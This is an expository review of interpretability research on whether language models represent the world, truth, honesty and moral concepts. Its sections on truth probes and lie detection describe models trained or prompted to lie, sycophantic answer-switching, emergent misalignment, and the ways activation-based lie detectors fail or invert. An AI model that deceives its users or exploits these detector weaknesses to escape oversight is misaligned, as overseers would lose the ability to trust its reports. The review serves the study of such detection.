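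Later work has found more of this structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that language models arrange hues in a circle, like a colour wheel. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a three-dimensional subspace of a model's activations that encodes the positions of objects. To test whether the model uses this subspace, the researchers asked it where an object was, moved objects within the subspace just before it answered, and compared the answer with the new position. They conclude that the model does use the subspace to generate its answers.

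*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports more mixed results. On its spatial reasoning tasks, probes reached an R² of at most about 0.4. Patching activations in the middle layers reliably moved the model's answers towards the altered spatial situation, so the information did affect them. But the representations were short-lived and differed from task to task, and the model did not consistently rely on them to answer. This looks more like spatial information assembled for particular questions than a permanent internal map.

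### Keeping track of a story

Stories are a closer parallel to Othello, since a reader has to update a situation as events change it. If a box holds only a key and someone takes it out, the box is now empty, even if the text never says so. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) fine-tuned pretrained models on texts about changing situations and found that linear probes could read the states of objects from the activations. Kim and Schuster (2023) later showed that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases. They also asked models what numbered boxes contained after objects had been moved between them. Models trained only on text failed, even with 175 billion parameters, and the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had been trained heavily on code.

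The format of that test may explain some of the failures. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short, readable stories about characters moving objects, and tested both language models and 48 people on them. People's accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for those with three objects. A base model with only 410 million parameters matched people when Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong endings. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. Nonsense words and implausible objects made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually go. However, every question was about where an object ended up, so a model could often answer by finding the last place mentioned with that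 object, without tracking anything else.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, provide the best evidence so far about what happens inside the models. They returned to the box task, using texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe several changes, and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code as well as text. If it had kept track of the contents of every box throughout the text, a probe at the end should have been able to locate every object. For the objects that the text mentioned, such probes were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box named at the end were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that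 the model worked through the changes one after another in successive layers. It seems to gather the relevant facts all at once, and only when it reaches the incomplete sentence.

They tested part of this mechanism by patching. They ran the model on a second text with different objects in a different order, then inserted the middle-layer activations from that run at the last token of the original text. The model then named the objects in the original text that were in the same positions as the second text's answers. The inserted activations therefore carried a pointer to a place in the text, which later layers used to look up the object. In a related patching experiment, *Slot Machines* (2026) found that when models were asked which character came after another, they relied on information about the earlier character that was stored with the later one.

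When an object leaves a box, the model appears to tag the object rather than update the box's contents. The tag seems to suppress the object as an answer for every box, so an object later put into another box might stay suppressed. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict new kinds of error, found that models do make them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

Othello-GPT keeps track of the whole board because it needs the board for every move. A model reading about seven boxes needs the contents of only one, and only when it reaches the question, so it can leave the facts in the text and look back at them then. It still represents the contents of that box and uses information about the text to name them, so the claim that nothing inside it represents the situation is too strong. But this representation is much more limited than the mental picture a reader might build.

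### How the world leaves a trace in text

A model trained only on text can contain something like a map because the world affects which words people write together. Barenholtz found that longitude was associated with words that don't state it. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were among the words most closely associated with places further east, while "ucla" and "purdue" were closer to places further west.

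Karkada and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a simple case. Let Pᵢ be how often word i appears, and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j appear near each other. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(d),

where d is the distance between the two things in space or time and C is some function of that distance. If the words were unrelated, C would be 1. For nearby places or dates it is larger. For the months of the year, they prove that word vectors learned from such statistics must contain a circle, with the month numbered t at the point

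(a cos(2πt/12), a sin(2πt/12)),

where a sets the size of the circle. Years instead form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. In each case a linear probe can recover the date or position. The proofs cover only simple word vectors, but Karkada and colleagues found closely matching shapes inside large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has likewise fitted curved structures for time and space to Llama-2-7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

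The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often two months appear together, because many other words are also seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and enough words like this determine the order of the months.

If such statistics depend only on distance, they cannot determine which way is north, because a rotated or mirror-image map of the world would produce exactly the same numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark's results fit this. When they left a country out of the probe's training, the probe tended to put it in the right position relative to other places but the wrong absolute position. They suspect that the probe had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into ours. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation did worse than a guess at the average position. With the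 Americas left out, the probe on Llama-2-7B typically got their longitude wrong by about 150 degrees.

Language models can learn more than these statistics contain, because people also write that Scotland is north of England. But a model can learn such a fact only if someone has written it down, or has written enough related text for the model to infer it. Gurnee and Tegmark expected poor results for New York because most places in that dataset, such as individual schools and public housing blocks, are relatively obscure.

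## Do models represent truth, and do they represent their own honesty?

People who write text make mistakes, lie and invent things, so a language model has to learn to continue false statements as well as true ones. This training could still teach it to tell them apart, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. A model can therefore predict the rest of a passage better if it registers whether the passage has been accurate so far. They reproduced this in a one-layer toy transformer, which memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only later developed a direction that separated true from false statements, which improved its predictions. Researchers have looked for such a direction in large models, partly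 hoping to catch models that lie.

### Truth, belief and honesty

A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be tracking whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, or whether the model is outputting what it treats as true. Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, the answer is false but honest. If a user has told it to mislead people and it answers "Canberra", the answer is true but dishonest.

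*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the agent believes. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable agent that knows enough about its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. This makes truth and belief hard to separate in experiments, because researchers mostly test models on easy facts the models have learned correctly. On such facts, a "truth direction" could just as well be a belief direction. No probe can find the truth about something the model has neither learned nor worked out.

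Identifying lies also requires a working definition of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass these checks more often. Philosophers require more than consistency for something to count as a belief, but consistency is enough to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

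### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model treats as true without telling the probe which statements are true. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, answered "Yes" and answered "No". Their probe gave the two versions probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimised

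[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not just detect which word came last.

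Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The result that attracted the most attention came from one model, UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so those models could not be used to test whether the probe stays accurate when a model is misled.

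Properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula. If every question also mentioned what someone called Alice thought, "agrees with Alice" would switch between the two versions just as "true" does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. The method also does not identify which of its two groups is the true one, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

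### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on the activations for statements labelled true or false. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". A classifier trained only on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" could be detecting that the two names are associated. This is a likely reason for the failure, because the same two names appear in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false.

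In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed their data to rule this out. They wrote simple statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions of the city and Spanish statements. Among the negated statements, the false ones tend to be more probable. For example, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B gave it was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. Training a probe on plain and negated statements together therefore removes word association as a cue to truth, much as balanced data would remove violence as a cue to wrongness.

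Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used this information. They had Llama-2-13B label statements TRUE or FALSE, and copied activations from its run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into its run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying them at the end of the statement, where the model had processed the whole claim, pushed the label towards TRUE. In later experiments, interventions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They conclude that large enough models represent truth along a direction. Size seems to matter, because the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the same for both in the 70-billion-parameter model.

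In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negation with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account of the activation is

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose sign depends on negation. A probe trained only on plain statements finds roughly t_G + t_P. On a negated statement, the part of the activation that depends on truth is τ(t_G − t_P), so the probe's score is

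τ (t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at different depths. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G only about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions each explained about a third. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P, and the probe transferred well.

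Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly whether a sentence is negated. The formula suggests something slightly different, because the product τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, with or without a "not". The early layers seem to have retrieved the link between Paris and France but not yet applied the "not".

Fitting both directions together gives a fairly robust probe. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the direction typically detected only half of the statements it should have, even with an AUROC of about 0.96.

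### How much does the wording explain?

Garg calculated floors for Marks and Tegmark's data from short sequences of characters and words in each statement. Within most of the datasets, the floor was near chance. For the number comparisons, it was between 0.97 and 0.99, because the words for the numbers determine whether a statement like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is true. A probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore shows almost nothing beyond what is already in the text.

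Transfer between topics is much better evidence. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, a wording classifier was right 49% of the time, which is chance, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on city statements and tested on negated translations, the classifier scored 50% and the probes 96% to 99%. The wording of "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" doesn't show that it is true. The model has to compare the sentence with what it has learned about Spanish, and the result lies along a direction that also separates true from false statements about cities or numbers. This counts against the claim that nothing inside a language model represents the world its text is about, although the direction could still be tracking what the model treats as true rather than what is true.

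The direction is less reliable when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts and to pairs of facts, but poorly to these counts. A probe trained on counts from lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on equations with two operations also did poorly on equations with three, scoring below 0.65.

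The 0.82 shows that the activations contained some information about whether the longer counts were correct, so the model's ignorance does not fully explain the failure to transfer. It may explain the failure on the longest sums, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge the statements in its output, and a probe for belief should find nothing if the model had not worked out an answer. They also found that a probe trained with "Is the following correct?" before simple facts was nearly at right angles to one trained without the question.

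### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional**, such as that a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical**, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
- **Logical**, such as that if a = b and b = c, then a = c.
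- **Fictional**, such as that Peter Pan can fly.
- **Ethical**, in which a user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

The actions in the ethical set came from ETHICS, a dataset of short everyday scenarios with moral labels. "Ethical truth" therefore meant that the reply agreed with the dataset's label, which does not show that the model has a concept of wrongness.

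Probes trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the others but failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted the answer as a lie if the model switched from A to D because the user preferred D, and as honest if the model kept A when the user preferred A.

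For *expectation-inverted lying*, the user told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person" before a true or false statement. Since the user now expected falsehoods, a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. This is at least partly because true statements were labeled as lies in training, so a probe that picked up literal truth would score true and false statements in reverse on the other data.

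Both labels are open to question. If a model asked to play a liar says something true, it disobeys, but it is hard to see whom it deceives. In the sycophancy data, the model might have deferred to a self-described expert, in which case it changed its belief and did not lie. It switched only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident, which is as consistent with deference as with flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but the failed transfer still does not show that the model was hiding what it believed.

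When they trained a probe on all the domains together, it worked on all of them. They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work in a single domain. To separate these, they repeatedly trained a probe on all the domains and removed the direction it found, then trained new probes on one domain at a time. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The directions found by the single-domain probes worked well in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

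They could also predict which probes would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary explained 98%:

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes could look unrelated in the full space and still classify statements almost identically. Finding that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles is therefore weaker evidence of separate notions of truth than it seems.

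The success of joint training is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe trained on labelled examples from every domain can combine several narrow directions into one that fits them all. The steering experiment by Ying and colleagues is some evidence that this happens. On 1,024 factual questions, they added directions to the activations of Llama-8B and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. Their results do not conflict with Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, which had the model judge a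 statement rather than recall a fact.

Post-training seems to have made sycophantic answers harder to detect. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained as assistants.

### How a truth probe can come out upside down

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for an AUROC well below 0.5 on a deceptive model than that the model has learned to hide the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the correct value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

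| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe trained only on the ally rows has the same training labels as an answer probe, because the secret value and the required answer are identical there. If the probe has learned the answer instead of the truth, it will rank the rival cases backwards, because the required answer in those cases is the opposite of the secret value. A probe with an AUROC of a for truth on the rival rows always has an AUROC of 1 − a for the answer, so a truth score near 0 is a nearly perfect answer score.

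Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong value every time. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so the probe could not rely on a particular letter. At the last layer, probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. Probes trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true value. No weighted sum of the required answer and the asker's role could have produced it, for the same reason that a linear probe could not find black discs in Othello-GPT.

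The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may simply have read a copy of the value from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which copying can't easily explain. But that model lied to rivals only about half the time, so the result only partly replicates the main one. It is also unclear whether the fully deceptive Gemma model used the direction, since adding it to that model's activations made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers truthful.

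Testing a probe on additional honest examples would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, one newly trained and the other trained on a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on trials with allies, but on the same set of trials with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Role-play and obedience

Obedience causes similar problems for probes outside this game. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight published probes. In the first column of scores below, the true answers come after the assistant's prompt and the false ones come after the character's, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both come after the character's prompt. In the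 third, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. For example, when the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the wrong answer is "[11]" and the right one is "(13)". The scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Right answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
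| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the published probes did well on the first test, but seven of the eight scored clearly below 0.5 on the third. The eighth scored 0.956 there but gave inverted results on other tests. In the probes' training data, true answers had usually also been obedient ones. Von Klinski and colleagues broke this link by adding examples in which the system prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly. They acknowledge that the perfect score on the third test is unsurprising after this training. The 0.976 on characters is therefore more informative.

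They kept only questions that the model normally answered correctly, so the probe could be tracking either truth or the model's default belief. It does not track honesty in the everyday sense. When a model plays a flat-earther at a user's request, it deceives nobody, but they count its answers as lies because a reader could still be misinformed. Some confounds also remain unidentified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known confounds but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

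In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model comes to represent a character's false beliefs as true. They scaled truth-probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, and used false claims that historical figures would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures changed what it said but had little effect on its representation of truth. Fine-tuning it to do so raised the claims' scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims under challenge 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

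They compared this with *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful more generally. After that fine-tuning, probe scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Character training led the model to defend false claims about as often, but with less than half the shift in probe scores, so the two measures of belief do not agree closely. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probes may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

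### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

A model can use the same words, "I do not know the answer", to lie or to tell the truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses replies in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In 78 cases the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and in 112 it had not.

They compared two kinds of direction. A *persona direction* is the average activation when the model plays deceptive characters minus the average when it plays honest ones. For the *knowledge direction*, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activation for one set from the average for the other. They used no examples of the model's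 own lies to build this direction.

Persona directions detected many other lies well. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. But on the identical denials, the three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.73, and random directions reached 0.733. The persona directions had mostly been responding to the wording of a denial. The knowledge direction scored 0.793. It also beat random directions on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The questions are a possible confound, since a classifier given only their text could separate answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

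The knowledge direction tracks what the model knows, and a lie can be identified only by comparing this with what the model said. A lie detector can therefore succeed without finding any representation of dishonesty. The evidence that models have such a representation is thin, because probes meant to find it have often turned out to track obedience, the prompt or the wording. Steering provides a little support. Adding a persona direction cut the rate at which Llama revealed an embarrassing fact from 48% to 20% across 27 scenarios, although Al Zami and colleagues note that this may have worked by changing the model's manner of speaking.

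These detectors also miss too many lies to be reliable. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers, and none caught half the lies on any model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm those beliefs. Every detector that read activations did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

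## Do models represent moral concepts or only moral vocabulary?

Ying and colleagues' test of "ethical truth" could not show whether a model has a concept of wrongness. Other researchers have looked for moral concepts directly, but people describe wrongdoing in characteristic words, such as "steal", "cruel" and "betray". In all of this work, a direction that separates descriptions of wrong acts from other text could therefore be tracking a moral concept, those words, how upsetting the text is, or its topic.

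### The first "moral direction"

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put each of 54 verbs, such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", into ten questions of the form "Should I lie?". They used a version of BERT adapted to produce one list of numbers per sentence, and averaged the ten lists for each verb. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to these averages. This direction accounted for 25.6% of the variation and ran from "kill" and "murder" at one end to "congratulate" and "smile" at the other. A phrase's moral score is its position along the direction, scaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

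PCA uses no labels, but the choice of verbs here supplied much of the information that labels would have. Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs that an earlier embedding method had rated as positive or negative, and added some neutral ones. With random verbs, the leading direction accounted for only 14.7% of the variation on average, and its scores correlated at best moderately with people's ratings. So morality was the main difference among these 54 verbs, but not among verbs in general.

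To compare the scores with human opinion, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers in ten countries to answer yes or no to 117 questions, such as whether one should steal money. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79. The score responds to context, since "killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0. But "helping old people" scored only 0.1, although nearly everyone approved of it, and "eating meat" scored −0.6, although the online workers averaged 0.8. They say the scores of positive and negative actions are difficult to predict. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between clearly good and clearly bad acts.

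A test on 966 pairs of sentences is more informative, because the two sentences in each pair share most of their words. In one pair, someone fires a gun at a paper target in one sentence and at a person in the other. The score correctly indicated which sentence was more acceptable in 84.2% of pairs. But the few words that differ can still reveal the answer. In another pair, someone hides during a game of hide and seek in one sentence and from a partner they have cheated on in the other. The less acceptable sentence could be identified with a list of bad words that includes "cheated".

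Schramowski and colleagues also used the score to filter GPT-2's output. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of ten fell from 71% to 31%. This shows that the score is useful, but not that either model uses the direction, because BERT was scoring GPT-2's output. The researchers state that they do not aim to show that such models "understand" morality.

### The same direction in five languages

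Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the procedure in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. When they averaged a model's activations over the tokens of a sentence, most models' scores correlated little or not at all with the human ratings. For English in the multilingual model XLM-R, the correlation was −0.30. After they trained the models further on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages.

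Bender and Koller exempted this kind of labelled data from the form-without-meaning objection. Schramowski and colleagues used a version of BERT from the same family of sentence-tuned models, so the first moral direction is weak evidence about what a model learns from text alone. However, a Chinese BERT still reached 0.70 without the extra training, and a multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English.

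Hämmerl and colleagues also scored translated film subtitles and read the 500 pairs with the largest disagreements in each comparison. The English models gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of "like you". XLM-R scored the German for "Pure poison" at 0.65, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". It scored the German for "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90, for no obvious reason. These are the worst cases, but one would expect such errors from a direction that adds up the associations of individual words. To get coherent scores on a standard moral questionnaire, Hämmerl and colleagues had to remove "not" and "never" and reword other items. Even then, no model's scores matched the average human answers from any country they compared.

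In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues made the search for such directions part of a general method, *Representation Engineering*, which later researchers have used to read concepts and to steer with them. One version takes pairs of texts that differ in the concept, subtracts one text's activation from the other's, and applies PCA to the differences. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried this on moral and neutral sentences, but the leading direction accounted for only 8% to 11% of the variation and classified sentences badly. Reblitz-Richardson blames the small number of pairs, about 32 for each moral category. Standard PCA also begins by subtracting the average difference, which is what the pairs have in common, so the poor result may be due more to the procedure than to the models.

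### From one direction to five foundations

Later studies replace the single scale from bad to good with the categories of Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. It also predicts that these concerns form two groups, one that protects individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and one that binds people into communities (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

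Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models and seven were the matching assistants. The study went as follows:

1. They took a standard set of one-sentence scenarios and used GPT-5-mini to expand it to about 200 per foundation. In one care scenario, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Human experts reviewed the new scenarios.
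2. As a control, they built an equally large set about breaches of social convention, so that a mere response to odd behaviour would cancel out.
3. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector between each foundation's scenarios and the control scenarios.
4. They scored Reddit posts along each vector and compared the scores with labels that people had given the posts.
5. They looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that pointed most nearly in the same direction as each vector.
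6. They steered the models with the vectors and recorded how their answers to a moral questionnaire changed.

In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher on its vector than non-moral posts did, at the best layer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations emerge as separate directions from next-token prediction alone. But the effect is small. The median AUROC across the base models was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, and the best model averaged 0.66 across the five foundations. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same posts, which inflates the scores. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers.

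The models may have the concepts despite low scores on Reddit, because Reddit posts look nothing like one-sentence scenarios and the last token of a rambling post may carry little of its moral content. But a comparison with non-moral posts cannot show that a direction is specific to one foundation, since a general detector of moral language would also do well on that comparison.

The vectors existed before post-training, but post-training changed them. It sharpened the care vector in Llama-3.1-8B and the sanctity vector in Mistral-7B, but weakened the vectors for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also cut the share of layers with reversed vectors from 33% to 4%.

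### What steering changed

Yu and colleagues added each vector to the activations at strengths of up to 20% of the activations' typical length. They calculated the answer to each questionnaire item from the probabilities the model gave to the ratings 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, the score on the matching foundation changed in the expected direction and roughly in proportion to the strength.

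The slopes for two models show how large the changes were. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42, so the strongest push moved the rating by about 1.42 × 0.2 = 0.28 points on the five-point scale. In the base version, it moved the rating by 0.08. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.52 and 0.03. The vectors barely moved the answers in these two base models, and base models matter most for the question of what text alone can teach. Steering with the ten closest sparse features usually had a larger effect than steering with the full vector.

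In this experiment, Yu and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random directions, even though they searched every layer for the steepest response. They also scored only the foundation that matched the vector, so a push towards care might have raised agreement with every moral statement. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. They steered along the difference between care and authority and used a separate questionnaire about values, on which scores for values such as benevolence should rise and those for values such as conformity should fall. Scores moved as predicted in 76% of cases across the 14 models, but two of the six measures largely average the others, so the six are not independent tests. The predicted shift away from political conservatism appeared in only four models.

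Steering had modest side effects on general ability. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points with the foundation vectors and 3.45 with the sparse features. One model scored 26% without steering, about what guessing would give, so its stable score doesn't show that steering preserved its ability. Yu and colleagues did not measure effects on refusals, bias or toxicity.

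### Six probes and what they share

Reblitz-Richardson studied how the directions relate to one another in three small base models from the OLMo family. For each of six foundations (the five above plus liberty), the dataset had 40 pairs of sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight, or 16 sentences. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but a perfect score on so few sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

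The more interesting result concerns the angles between the probes' weight vectors. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between two foundations was 0.26. A simple picture shows what this means. Suppose each direction w consists of a part u that all six share and a part e of its own, with u and all the e's at right angles to one another and of length 1:

wᵢ = √c u + √(1 − c) eᵢ

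The cosine between any two directions is then c. A value of 1 would mean a single moral detector, and 0 would mean six unrelated ones. At 0.26, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six. Reblitz-Richardson calls this "integration", a precondition for moral reasoning.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was 0.013, which rules out that any six probes built this way would share a direction. It is much weaker evidence that the shared part is moral, because there is little reason to expect tense and sentiment to have anything in common, whereas the six moral foundations are varieties of one thing. A fairer comparison would use six varieties of something else, such as six kinds of illness or sport, which might well share a direction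 too.

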